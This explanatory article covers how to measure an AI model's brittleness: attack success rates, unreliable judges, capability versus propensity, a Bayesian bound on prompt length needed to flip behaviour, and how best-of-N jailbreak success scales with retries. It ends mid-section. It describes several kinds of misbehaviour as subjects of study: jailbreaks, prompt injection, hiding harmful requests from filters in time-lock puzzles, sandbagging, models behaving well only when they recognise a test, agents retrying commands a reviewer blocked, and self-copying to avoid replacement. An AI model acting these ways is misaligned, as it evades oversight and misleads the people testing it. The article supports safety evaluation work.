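# Measuring how brittle an AI model is: how hard it is to elicit undesired behaviour, and what that shows

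## What safety tests measure and what a pass leaves out

The brittleness of an AI model is how easily its safe behaviour can be turned into undesired behaviour. Undesired behaviour is the specific output or action that a test looks for, such as help with building a weapon or an unauthorised change to somebody's files. A model may produce it on the first request, or only after hundreds of attempts or weeks of work by a specialist. Testers use the term "elicitation" for any deliberate effort to bring out a behaviour or an ability. They can measure that effort in attempts, computing power, money, expert hours, steps of retraining, or pressure in a staged situation. Published safety results often omit this measurement and give only a pass or fail, or a percentage that combines many such verdicts.

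### How a model comes to answer or refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. Software then picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. Another setting, the seed, is the number that starts the random draws, so a tester who keeps the seed and everything else fixed should get the same answer again. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, although tiny differences in how graphics chips do the arithmetic can still change the answer.

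Any one answer is a sample from the many that the model could have given. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put each of 876 harmful requests to four small models twenty times, varying the temperature and the seed, and found that a model sometimes refused a request on one run and answered it on another. A single refusal therefore doesn't show that the model will refuse the same request every time.

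The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training adjusts the weights further, using examples of good answers and a system of rewards and penalties. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It changes which answers are likely, but it may leave what the model learned earlier largely intact. Developers who don't want the model to have harmful knowledge have to filter it out of the pre-training data or try to train it out later, and current methods for training it out are not robust.

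Refusal training is one kind of safeguard, meaning anything developers put in place to prevent misuse. Commercial services usually combine several. One filter may screen what users type, another may screen what the model writes, and monitoring software may check accounts for signs of malicious use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released its GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, automatic classifiers and after-the-fact detection as layers of safeguards.

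A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should stop. Some jailbreaks work on a single request, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more useful to whoever finds it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

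### Inside a test

Suppose testers want to know whether a model will help with cybercrime. They first define what counts as help. Then they need a way to provoke it, usually a list of harmful requests if the model is a chatbot. Researchers share standard lists so that they can compare results. The testers may send the requests unchanged or wrap them in a jailbreak.

Testing an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, requires a scenario. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes one set in an office. A second model, which reviews risky commands, has just blocked something the agent tried to do and told it not to attempt anything similar. The agent can stop or look for a safer route. OpenAI counts it as a failure if the agent sends much the same command again or exploits a gap in the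 reviewer's configuration.

Next the testers collect one or more samples for each prompt or scenario and determine which ones show the undesired behaviour. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so the judge is usually a program, such as a classifier trained for the purpose or an ordinary chat model with grading instructions. From the judge's labels the testers compute an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests (or of attempts) for which the attack produced the undesired behaviour.

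People usually trust the judge too much. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared both kinds of program with the majority verdicts of human readers, and found that the success rate for the same set of answers varied widely depending on which judge scored them. Chat-model judges were also easy to fool, since adding a sentence of refusal before a harmful answer could be enough to flip the verdict. Even a reliable judge needs a rule for answers that give some of the information along with a warning. Larsen gave such answers their own label. A test with only two labels has to count them as either successes or failures, and that choice changes the score.

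A pass means that a particular judge found no undesired behaviour, or less than a set threshold, in a particular set of samples. Those samples came from one version of the model, under one set of prompts or scenarios, with a given number of attempts and with certain safeguards on or off. OpenAI, for example, runs its jailbreak tests without the filters that surround the model in the product, so its scores measure only the model's own resistance.

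Whether the verdict holds under other conditions is an inference, and it can be wrong for more than one reason. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on models that recognise when someone is testing them, uses terms from measurement theory to distinguish three questions. Construct validity concerns whether a procedure measures the property its designers had in mind, ecological validity concerns whether the setting resembles real use, and inference validity concerns which conclusions the observations justify. A model could refuse every request on a list because its developer trained it on that list, in which case the test would have measured familiarity with the list.

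Failures on safety tests also need careful interpretation. OpenAI builds some of its test sets from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so failing a tenth of such a test does not mean that a model misbehaves in a tenth of its conversations. OpenAI also says that finding no failures in its agent tests does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

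### Harm with and without a malicious user

The examples so far have mixed two different dangers. The first is that a person seeks harmful help and the model gives it. The second is that the model does damage when nobody has asked for anything harmful. For example, an agent told to fix a bug might use a password it has no permission to use, or delete a colleague's backup to free up space. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies the first danger as malicious use and the second as a malfunction. OpenAI treats them as two pathways to severe harm from cyberattacks, each needing its own protection, and notes that unauthorised action by the model is a danger during development as well as after release.

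This distinction affects what to measure. A malicious user can change tactics after every refusal and will stop when the result is no longer worth the effort, so it makes sense to ask how many hours or dollars they would need. When a model misbehaves unasked, there is no attacker's effort to measure. Pressure comes from the situation instead, such as how hard the task is, what stands in the way, or what the model would gain by ignoring a rule. The useful question is then how much pressure it takes to produce the behaviour, and whether ordinary work ever involves that much.

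A few cases, such as prompt injection, fall between the two. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent working for a user reads and follows them. The user did nothing wrong, but an attacker with limited resources is still involved, so prompt injection belongs with misuse when the aim is to measure how much effort an attack takes.

### Will it, and can it

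A further distinction, between capability and propensity, applies to both dangers. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. More exactly, a model's capability is how difficult a task it can carry out when someone directs it fully at that task. Its propensity is how likely it is to show a behaviour under given circumstances and incentives.

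A model's ability to carry out a harmful request and its tendency to comply can vary independently. For example, a strong coding model with no refusal training, asked for software that breaks into a company's server, would write software that works. After refusal training, the same model would decline, though it would still have the skill. A small, much weaker model with no refusal training would agree but return code that does not run. With refusal training, the small model would decline a request it could not have fulfilled anyway.

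Once trained to refuse, the strong model and the weak one give a tester the same answer, so a refusal alone doesn't show whether a model has a dangerous ability. But someone who gets past the weak model's refusal gets code that doesn't work, while someone who gets past the strong model's gets a weapon. Brittleness therefore matters most in models that could do harm but don't. A weak model that is willing to do harm but unable to is no great danger today, though its willingness is a bad sign for a more capable successor trained in the same way.

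How hard testers should push a model depends on whether they want to know what it can do or what it will do. To find out what it can do, they should push as hard as they are able, with better prompts, tools and repeated tries, because a half-hearted attempt understates the ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim which omits how testers elicited the capability is really a claim about a test configuration. A model may also perform below its real ability on a test, which testers call sandbagging. Pushing harder is not always better for finding out what a model will do, because the circumstances are part of what testers are measuring. A tester who pushes hard enough ends up describing the model's behaviour under that pressure, which may be nothing like the behaviour users will meet.

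### Two models, ten tries

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what pass/fail scoring leaves out. Someone asks two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten attempts and records only whether the attack succeeded, both models have an attack success rate of 100%.

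The second model's result also depends on how many attempts the testers make. If they had stopped after five, the first model would have failed and the second would have passed, even though the models themselves would be the same.

Whether the difference between one attempt and ten matters depends on who is asking. Somebody who types a harmful request on impulse may give up after two refusals, and a service that watches for repeated harmful requests may close the account before the tenth. For an attacker with a script, ten attempts are hardly more trouble than one. Unless a test result includes the number of attempts, readers can't tell which of these people the model would have stopped. Some developers now publish this number. OpenAI, for example, tests models against automated attackers that adjust their approach over a conversation. It reports results for a range of limits on the number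 of attempts, and a result counts as a pass only if the model resists every attempt within the limit.

The number of attempts only partly measures how hard it is to elicit undesired behaviour because, as Ehghaghi and colleagues point out, one attack may take vastly more computation per attempt than another.

### An older idea from security

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Almost any lock can be broken, so they ask what breaking it would take, which they call the work factor. The IADC Lexicon's *Work Factor* entry, which the drilling industry adapted from a US government glossary, defines it as an estimate of the effort or time that a potential adversary with "specified expertise and resources" would need to overcome a protective measure. The expertise and resources must be specified because the difficulty depends on them. There are 456,976 possible four-letter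 passwords, which is enough to hinder a person typing guesses at a keyboard but not a computer that tries a million a second.

NIST, the US standards agency, rates the strength of a cipher by the number of operations needed to break it, and engineers can often estimate that number from the design. Nobody can do this calculation for a language model, because breaking one usually means finding an unknown weakness, and nobody can predict how long the search will take. Testers therefore have to try to break the model and record how much effort it takes. If a skilled team finds a jailbreak in forty hours, this shows that forty hours can be enough, but a better or luckier team might need only four.

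Ehghaghi and colleagues explicitly draw the comparison with the work factor. They suggest that, because perfect robustness is unattainable, defenders should aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers would commit. This approach suits misuse well but only loosely fits a model that misbehaves without being asked to, because there is no attacker to deter. In that case, the degree of situational pressure has to replace the attacker's resources as the measure.

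The wish for this sort of exactness in AI testing grew out of frustration with the tests. Around 2024, some of the people who run them began to call for a science of evaluation. They had seen scores change when someone relabelled the answer options or added a space, at a time when developers were starting to tie decisions about releasing models to such scores. They pointed out that manufacturers test even shoes more systematically, and suggested, among other things, reporting how much computation it took to bring out a behaviour for the first time. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) objects that safety tests still lack standard units and that their scores measure safety only indirectly, because test designers turn an abstract notion of safety into a set of prompts and then reduce the answers to a number. It asks designers to explain how that number relates to the harm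 they are worried about.

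## Why safety is a matter of degree

To say how a test score relates to harm, a tester needs some idea of what kind of property the test measures. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann et al., 2026) argues that capabilities and propensities are dispositions. A disposition concerns what something would do under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. The standard example is fragility. A wine glass sitting untouched on a shelf is fragile because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. Likewise, a model with a low propensity to reveal information about explosives would rarely do so, even if strongly encouraged.

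To measure how fragile a glass is, an engineer hits it harder and harder and records the force at which it breaks. AI testers more often report an average over whatever tasks they have available. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping a hand, some chocolate and a few tubes of unknown liquid into it and counting how many react. If five out of eight react, the temperature is recorded as 62.5%. Hotter tea will tend to score higher, but the score also depends on which objects were dipped.

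### Measuring a disposition

The quantity that Voudouris and colleagues want testers to estimate is

p(v | π, θ)

which reads "the probability of v, given π and θ". Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving out forbidden instructions. The Greek letter π (which has nothing to do with circles) stands for the features of the situation that influence the behaviour. For a glass, the main one is the force of the blow. For a chatbot, they might include how urgent the user's need sounds. The last symbol, θ, stands for whatever it is about the system itself that matters, such as the material of the glass or the weights of the model. Testers usually can't observe θ directly, but they can hold it fixed by testing the same system throughout. They then change π step by step and record how often v occurs. The result is a curve, or a surface if they vary several features at once. A pass/fail test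 checks a few points on it and discards the rest.

Treating safety as a disposition brings three commitments. First, the behaviour must have a causal basis, meaning that properties of the system and the situation together produce it. Testers can establish that urgency makes a model more compliant without understanding its weights, just as they can establish that harder blows break more glasses without knowing anything about molecules. Second, dispositions come in degrees, so one material can be slightly more fragile than another. Third, it must make sense to compare two systems even if nobody has tested them in identical circumstances.

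Comparability is the hardest of these to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that striking, twisting and shaking may all count as tests of fragility. A glass that survives a heavier blow than another could still crack first when twisted. Similarly, a model might refuse a harmful request repeated a hundred times, yet comply immediately when a user gives a plausible excuse. It could then be more robust than another model in one respect and less robust in another, with no obvious way to combine the two. Anyone who claims that one model is safer than another therefore needs to say in which respect.

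The same formula covers both capability and propensity because they differ only in which part of π the tester varies. To measure capability, the tester varies task demands, which make a behaviour harder or easier to carry out. For arithmetic, these could be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. To measure propensity, the tester varies incentives, which make a behaviour more or less attractive. For forbidden advice, these could be how well the user justifies the request, how vulnerable the user seems and whether anyone appears to be monitoring the conversation. Some features affect both difficulty and attractiveness. A tight deadline makes a task harder and a forbidden shortcut more tempting, so a tester who varies only the deadline can't tell which effect caused a failure.

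On this view, finding a jailbreak does not by itself measure a model's propensity to misbehave. Voudouris and colleagues object that attackers explore only a small, specially chosen set of situations, and that their successes don't show whether a model misbehaves routinely or only under contrived provocation. The objection is fair when the concern is a model that misbehaves unasked, but it matters less for misuse, because malicious users will look for exactly those situations.

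### What a verdict leaves out

In October 2026 the London group Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 134 models, using 627 requests of the kind a terrorist would need answered to plan an attack. The National reported in *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) that 81 models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and only two passed, both provisionally. A pass-or-fail result may alarm a government into acting, but when 132 of 134 models fail, it is little help to a school or business that wants to choose the safest one.

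The rates behind the verdict are more informative. Users who said they were terrorists planning an atrocity got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, while users who said they were safety researchers got one 16.9% of the time. In the notation above, the testers changed one feature of π, the stated purpose, and v became almost nine times as likely. Two purposes give only two points on a curve, and the rates are pooled across all the models. Even so, they show a weakness that a developer could work on. The group wants developers to measure how hard it is to strip each model of its safety measures, and to publish the results.

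High pass rates raise the same difficulty, which the essay *calibrating alignment evals* illustrates with a pass rate of 97%. Without further measurements, we can infer very little from that figure about how often the model would fail under slightly different conditions, or about the smallest misalignment the test could have detected.

### Why "never" is rarely available

Safety is a matter of degree because most training methods make harmful behaviour less likely without reducing its probability to zero. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) call these methods "support-preserving" because the model can still write anything it could have written before training, only with a lower probability.

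A nonzero chance of harmful output is little cause for worry by itself. A program that typed letters at random would also have some chance of producing a recipe for nerve gas. If a model gave each token of a particular 200-token answer a probability of one in a thousand, the probability of the whole answer would be 10^-600, which is effectively zero. The worry is justified only if a user has a way to turn a tiny probability into a large one.

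Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, supply one. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. It is as if a coin, heavily weighted towards the good side, decided at the outset which of two writers would produce the whole text. Let α be the probability of the bad writer before anyone has typed anything. A prompt then acts as evidence about which writer is at work, because the model has to continue the text in a way that fits what is already there. If the bad writer would have been much more likely to produce the prompt, the bad writer becomes the more likely one to continue it. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

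odds of bad to good = [α / (1 − α)] × [P_bad(prompt) / P_good(prompt)]

Now suppose that each token of the prompt favours the bad writer by β nats. A nat is a unit of evidence based on natural logarithms, and β nats multiply the odds by e^β. With β = 0.1, each token is about 10.5% more likely to come from the bad writer than from the good one. After n tokens the evidence has multiplied the odds by e^(βn). The two writers are equally likely when

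[α / (1 − α)] × e^(βn) = 1

and, since 1 − α is almost exactly 1 when α is small, this gives

n ≈ ln(1/α) / β

If α is one in a million (10^-6), ln(1/α) is 13.8, so a prompt of about 138 tokens, or roughly a hundred English words, brings the bad writer to even odds. If training makes the bad writer a million times rarer still, so that α is 10^-12, the attacker needs about 276 tokens, which is only twice as many.

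The change is also abrupt. With α at 10^-6, the bad writer's probability is about one in a thousand after 69 tokens and one in a hundred after 92. It rises to a half at 138 tokens and 99% at 184. A tester who tried prompts of up to 69 tokens would see an almost perfectly safe model and little sign that the change was close.

Wolf and colleagues prove a more general theorem, which counts sentences instead of tokens. They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and show that a prompt of length

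(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

is enough to bring the model's expected score to within ε of the bad writer's worst guaranteed level. They also estimated the quantities on Meta's Llama 2 models, and found ln(1/α) between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20 nats per sentence. For one chat model, ln(1/α)/β came to about three sentences, and prompts of around that length did turn its behaviour bad. If a sentence has twenty tokens, their range for β works out at 0.25 to 1 nat per token, so the 0.1 used above is cautious by comparison. The behaviours they tested were mild, however, such as being disagreeable or hostile to immigration. Since nobody can extract a model's bad component, they also had to use a copy that they had retrained to behave badly as a stand-in.

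Several common defences lengthen the prompt an attack needs without making the attack impossible. Opening instructions that tell the model to behave well count as evidence for the good writer, and in the experiment they delayed the change to bad behaviour by about one sentence. In a conversation, each refusal becomes part of the text and has the same effect, so the user has to supply more text to outweigh it. A developer can also generate N answers and show only the best-behaved one, which adds (ln N)/β to the guaranteed length, or 46 tokens for a hundred answers when β is 0.1.

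Safety training might even undo some of its own benefit. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times larger after such training than before it, and conjecture that training makes the bad writer rarer (lower α) but also easier to tell apart from the good one (higher β). Suppose, for example, that training lowered α from 10^-2 to 10^-12 while raising β from 0.02 to 0.1. The prompt needed for even odds would grow only from about 230 tokens to 276, even though the probability of bad behaviour had fallen ten-billionfold.

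### Where real systems depart from the formula

The derivation assumes that every token supplies the same amount of evidence, regardless of how many came before it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a closely related mathematical model on small open language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They filled prompts with up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions as a particular persona, such as a psychopath, and measured how likely the language model was to answer the next question in the same way. The probability followed the S-shaped curve that Bayes' rule predicts, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. But each example added less evidence than the one before, with the total growing in proportion to the number of examples raised to a power below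 one.

This could make an attack much longer. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of tokens, and the first token still supplied 0.1 nats, the 138 tokens would become about 19,000 and the 276 would become about 76,000. Making the bad writer a million times rarer would then quadruple the length of the attacker's prompt instead of doubling it. Both prompts would still fit into the input of many current models. These figures are only an illustration, since Bigelow and colleagues counted examples rather than tokens. When they combined examples with direct adjustments to the model's internal activations, their predictions of where the behaviour would flip correlated with the real tipping points at 0.97. That is encouraging for forecasting brittleness, although the experiments covered only yes-or-no concepts and short, fixed answers.

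The formula also assumes that the attacker can find the right text. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but the proof builds it by sampling from the bad writer, which an ordinary user can't access. The number of tokens in a prompt is therefore a poor measure of elicitation effort, since a prompt that takes a minute to type may have taken weeks to find. The formula gives a reason to expect the effort to be finite, but only testing can show how large it is. Eliciting the bad writer also doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks, such as how to build a weapon. And the guarantee covers only the next sentence, while useful instructions may run to pages.

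The biggest difference between the formula and real use is that the formula describes a model on its own, while most people use a model with filters around it. A filter trained to tell bad writers from good ones should flag a prompt that is a million times more likely to come from a bad one. The attacker then has to find text that sways the model without triggering the filter, which is harder than swaying the model alone.

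Filters can't guarantee that a model will never misbehave, either. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a known amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and read the request. The filter doesn't, because it has to be much faster than the model to be worth running, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. A second proof covers filters that check the model's answers, in cases where harm is difficult to judge. Both proofs depend on standard assumptions in cryptography.

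These proofs establish that some models defeat every fast filter. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct behave in a contrived way, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. That is a good reason not to promise perfection, but it gives no estimate of how often any particular filter fails. Dutt and colleagues tried to measure this, and found that harmful output fell as filters did more work and then levelled off above zero. But they identified harm by looking for keywords, which can mistake a refusal for a harmful answer, so some of the remaining harm may be scoring error. Experience is better evidence than either result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

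When a model has filters, testers can measure the model alone or the model and filters together. Voudouris and colleagues compare a filtered model to a glass in a protective box, which makes the package less fragile but leaves the glass as fragile as before. Philosophers disagree about whether a well-packed glass is still disposed to break when struck, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but testers can avoid the dispute by measuring both. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the safety research organisation FAR.AI gives practical reasons for doing so. Tests of the whole package show whether the safeguards work, and tests of the bare model show how much damage to expect if they fail. A developer who tests only the whole package could mistake a weak model for a well-guarded one.

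### Objections to reporting degrees

Some harms are so severe that even one successful attack is too many. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that attacks models, says in The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that models should definitely not answer certain questions. If a model gives one person a working recipe for anthrax, having refused the previous ten thousand requests does not make that answer less dangerous. A graded report could make such a failure look like a good result.

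How rarely a model fails matters most to people who can't tolerate a single failure. If one model fails once in a million requests and another fails once in a trillion, both will almost certainly pass a test of a thousand requests. Over ten million requests, though, the first would fail about ten times and the second would probably not fail at all. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of such failures from a small test. Testers estimate how likely each prompt in the test is to elicit the behaviour, then use those probabilities to forecast failures across a far larger number of uses.

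When one success is enough to cause a disaster, the relevant figure is the least effort anyone has needed, not the average, because the most skilled attacker can find a jailbreak and share it with everyone else. If nobody has succeeded, the search so far gives only a lower bound. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers found no universal jailbreak for two models below an estimated cost of $14,000. Such figures can inform the decision to release a model, but someone still has to judge whether they are high enough.

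A more damaging objection is that nobody yet knows which conditions matter. Physicists know that force breaks glasses, but Voudouris and colleagues admit that AI testers have no mature theory of which features of a situation lead a model to, for example, deceive someone. Philosophers have a similar problem. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of possible cases where something strikes it, but nobody can say how to count those cases or weight them. An attack success rate has the same defect, because a tester can raise or lower it by choosing different prompts.

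A curve measured in one setting may also not hold in another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. In one of their examples, a model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to work out the same facts from office chat, emails and lists of files, and it could act instead of only answering. They see this difference as a strong reason to doubt that the answers predict the actions, but accept that this is an open empirical question.

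Early evidence suggests the problem is tractable. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) assumes that many propensities have an ideal range, since a model can be too cautious or too reckless, and estimates where a model falls relative to that range. The experimenters pushed six families of models in both directions. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than either alone. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the approach to more traits, using instructions that shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3. In both cases the researchers induced the tendencies they measured, and it is likely to be harder to predict what a model will do when nobody has pushed it.

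A pass/fail verdict also depends on conditions we don't understand but leaves them out of the report, so our ignorance of them is no reason to return to such verdicts. Voudouris and colleagues point out that people built useful thermometers while holding false theories of heat, because they stated their assumptions and could correct them. Lacking a theory also matters less for misuse, since attackers choose the conditions themselves and a thorough search can substitute for an explanation.

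Graded testing has no comparable answer to a model that hides its aims. Philosophers imagine a live wire attached to a device that cuts the current whenever something is about to touch it, so every test finds the wire dead. Similarly, a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would produce a flat curve, however much pressure testers applied, and more pressure might only make the test more obvious. Testers can vary the signs of monitoring as one more feature of π, but this helps only if some of their scenarios pass for real use. A bare pass would be just as wrong, but a detailed curve might inspire more misplaced confidence.

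### Characters that a prompt can summon

According to another argument, the difference between a brittle model and a misaligned one shrinks as models improve. Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction and research about rogue AI, so a capable one can predict what such a system would do. It can therefore also play the part when a prompt calls for it, using all of its ordinary skills. The developer has trained it to present a different character by default, but a skilled prompter can replace that character, sometimes just by describing a fictional situation and letting the model continue. By this argument, a developer whose model could convincingly play a dangerous superintelligence has already built one, because a prompt is enough to elicit it.

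A character's good manners are weak evidence of what the underlying model can do. Role play can also cause real harm, for example if an agent playing a villain deletes a hospital's records.

A model whose bad character appears only when someone summons it is safer than one whose bad character is the default. Developers can still trust the first, but not the second, to run safety tests, assist researchers and monitor other copies for signs of trouble. A character that disappears when the conversation ends is also less dangerous than one that pursues the same plan everywhere, although a user can save the prompt that summons it and reuse that prompt in an agent that runs for weeks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that nobody has yet shown that models can develop a stable goal of undermining human control, as opposed to a strategy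 that depends on the context.

The mixture formula helps to show where the disagreement lies. Ordinary work consists mostly of text that a well-behaved writer would be more likely to produce, so β is negative and each page makes the bad character less likely to appear. Prompts designed to elicit bad behaviour make β positive. The uncertain cases lie in between, such as an agent that spends days reading extremist forums for a moderation team, or one whose own earlier mistakes have filled its records with examples of bad conduct. Such text can make the bad character more likely to appear even if nobody intends any harm.

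## How failure grows with the number of attempts

The easiest way to try harder to elicit a behaviour is to repeat the request or reword it slightly, which may eventually produce an answer that the model gives very rarely. The number of attempts is the simplest measure of elicitation effort and the easiest to treat mathematically.

### At least one success

Suppose that a model gives the undesired answer to a particular request with probability p each time, and that one try has no influence on the next. The attacker fails on a single try with probability 1 − p, and on all of k tries with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success within k tries is therefore

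1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a probability p = 0.001 of success, a single try almost always fails. But the probability that 1,000 independent tries all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example in which each try has a probability p = 0.01 of success. Allowing 90 tries instead of one raises the success rate from 1% to about 60%, although the attack itself is no better.

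Someone who wants a single answer needs a jailbreak to work only once, but a criminal who sells jailbreaks to others needs them to work reliably. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore separates the probability of succeeding at least once in k tries from the probability of succeeding on every try, which is p^k if each try succeeds independently with probability p. If p is 0.5, an attacker who makes ten tries has a 99.9% chance of at least one success and a 0.1% chance of succeeding on all ten.

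### What an average hides

Testers rarely report p for a single request. They report an average over a list of requests, which hides how p varies between them, and that variation matters a great deal when attackers can retry. Suppose half the requests on a list have p = 0.002 and the other half have p = 0. The average single-try success rate is 0.1%, the same as if every request had p = 0.001. After 1,000 tries at each request, an attacker would have succeeded on 86% of the first half and none of the second, which is 43% of the list, and more tries could never raise that above 50%. If every request had p = 0.001, the attacker would have succeeded on 63% of the list after the same number of tries.

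In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card for its Claude Opus 5 model that includes results from an automated prompt injection attacker. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about 27 of them, but it did so in only 13. A similar test covered 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. There, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The attacker must therefore have succeeded in about 15 of its 200 attempts at that scenario, or 7.5%. A developer who saw only the average would not know that there was one specific weakness to fix.

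It also matters whether the percentage counts tries or scenarios. Anthropic reports that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a web-browsing agent using Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, when the attacker had 100 tries per environment. This could mean that nearly every try worked in about one environment in seventy, or that at least one try worked in every environment.

### How mixed difficulty produces a power law

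Real requests don't fall into two neat groups. Their values of p are spread over a range, which statisticians often describe with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

where α and β set the shape and have nothing to do with the α and β of the two-writer formula. A small α means that many requests have a p very close to zero. Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives the share of requests that the attacker has still not broken after k tries. When k is large, that share is approximately

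C × k^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. This is a power law. Each tenfold increase in tries divides the number of unbroken requests by the same factor, 10^α. For a single request, by contrast, the chance of surviving falls exponentially, so each extra try multiplies it by the same number.

The table compares three imaginary models with the same single-try success rate of 0.1%. In the last column, p follows a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 499.5.

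| Tries per request | Every request has p = 0.001 | Half have p = 0.002, half have p = 0 | Beta spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% | 42% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 78% |

A tester who stopped at 100 tries and looked only at the overall failure rate could hardly tell these models apart. By 10,000 tries, one model has failed on virtually every request, while another has stopped failing on any further requests. With the Beta spread, growth slows because the requests most likely to produce a failure tend to do so early, and those that remain are harder. The requests that still haven't produced a failure after 1,000 tries have an average p of about 0.00033, a third of the original average.

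Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) developed this explanation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Earlier experiments had given models many tries at mathematics problems, or attackers many tries at jailbreaks. In both cases the overall success rate followed a power law, although simple probability predicts an exponential for each item. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the overall curve is a power law exactly when the distribution of p is itself a power law near zero. In the earlier data, they found that individual problems and requests did follow exponentials, and that enough of the values of p were very small to produce the power law. The theory also explains why one model, Llama 3 8B, had not followed a power law. Attackers had broken it on every request within the allowed number of tries, so there were no very hard requests to slow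 the curve down.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a jailbreak attack that makes small random changes to how a request is written and submits new versions until one works or the attack reaches its limit on attempts. Of 159 harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% when each was asked once without changes, 41% within 100 altered attempts, and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered 89% within 10,000. These models are now old, and the general pattern of success rising with more attempts has held up better than the specific percentages.

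Hughes and colleagues fitted the attack success rate (ASR) after k tries with

−log(ASR) = a × k^(−b)

When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so this is nearly the same power law as before. Fitting this curve to Sonnet's two figures for altered tries gives b ≈ 0.28 and predicts a success rate of about 88% after 100,000 tries. If every request were equally hard, the 41% at 100 tries would imply almost 100% at 10,000. For text requests, forecasts from the first 1,000 tries were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points at 10,000, and consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates.

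More tries also give an automatic judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, then after 1,000 tries it will have flagged at least one harmless answer on 63% of requests, by the same formula as before. Results scored only by a program are therefore much less trustworthy after a long run of tries than after a short one. Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by reading every flagged answer.

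Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, improved the forecasts by estimating the Beta distribution directly. The obvious method is to take the observed success rate for each request and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^k. But a request with no successes in 100 tries then gets p = 0 and counts as safe forever, so the forecast comes out too low. Feng and colleagues instead find the α and β that best explain all the counts together, zeros included. They then scale up from the last observed point:

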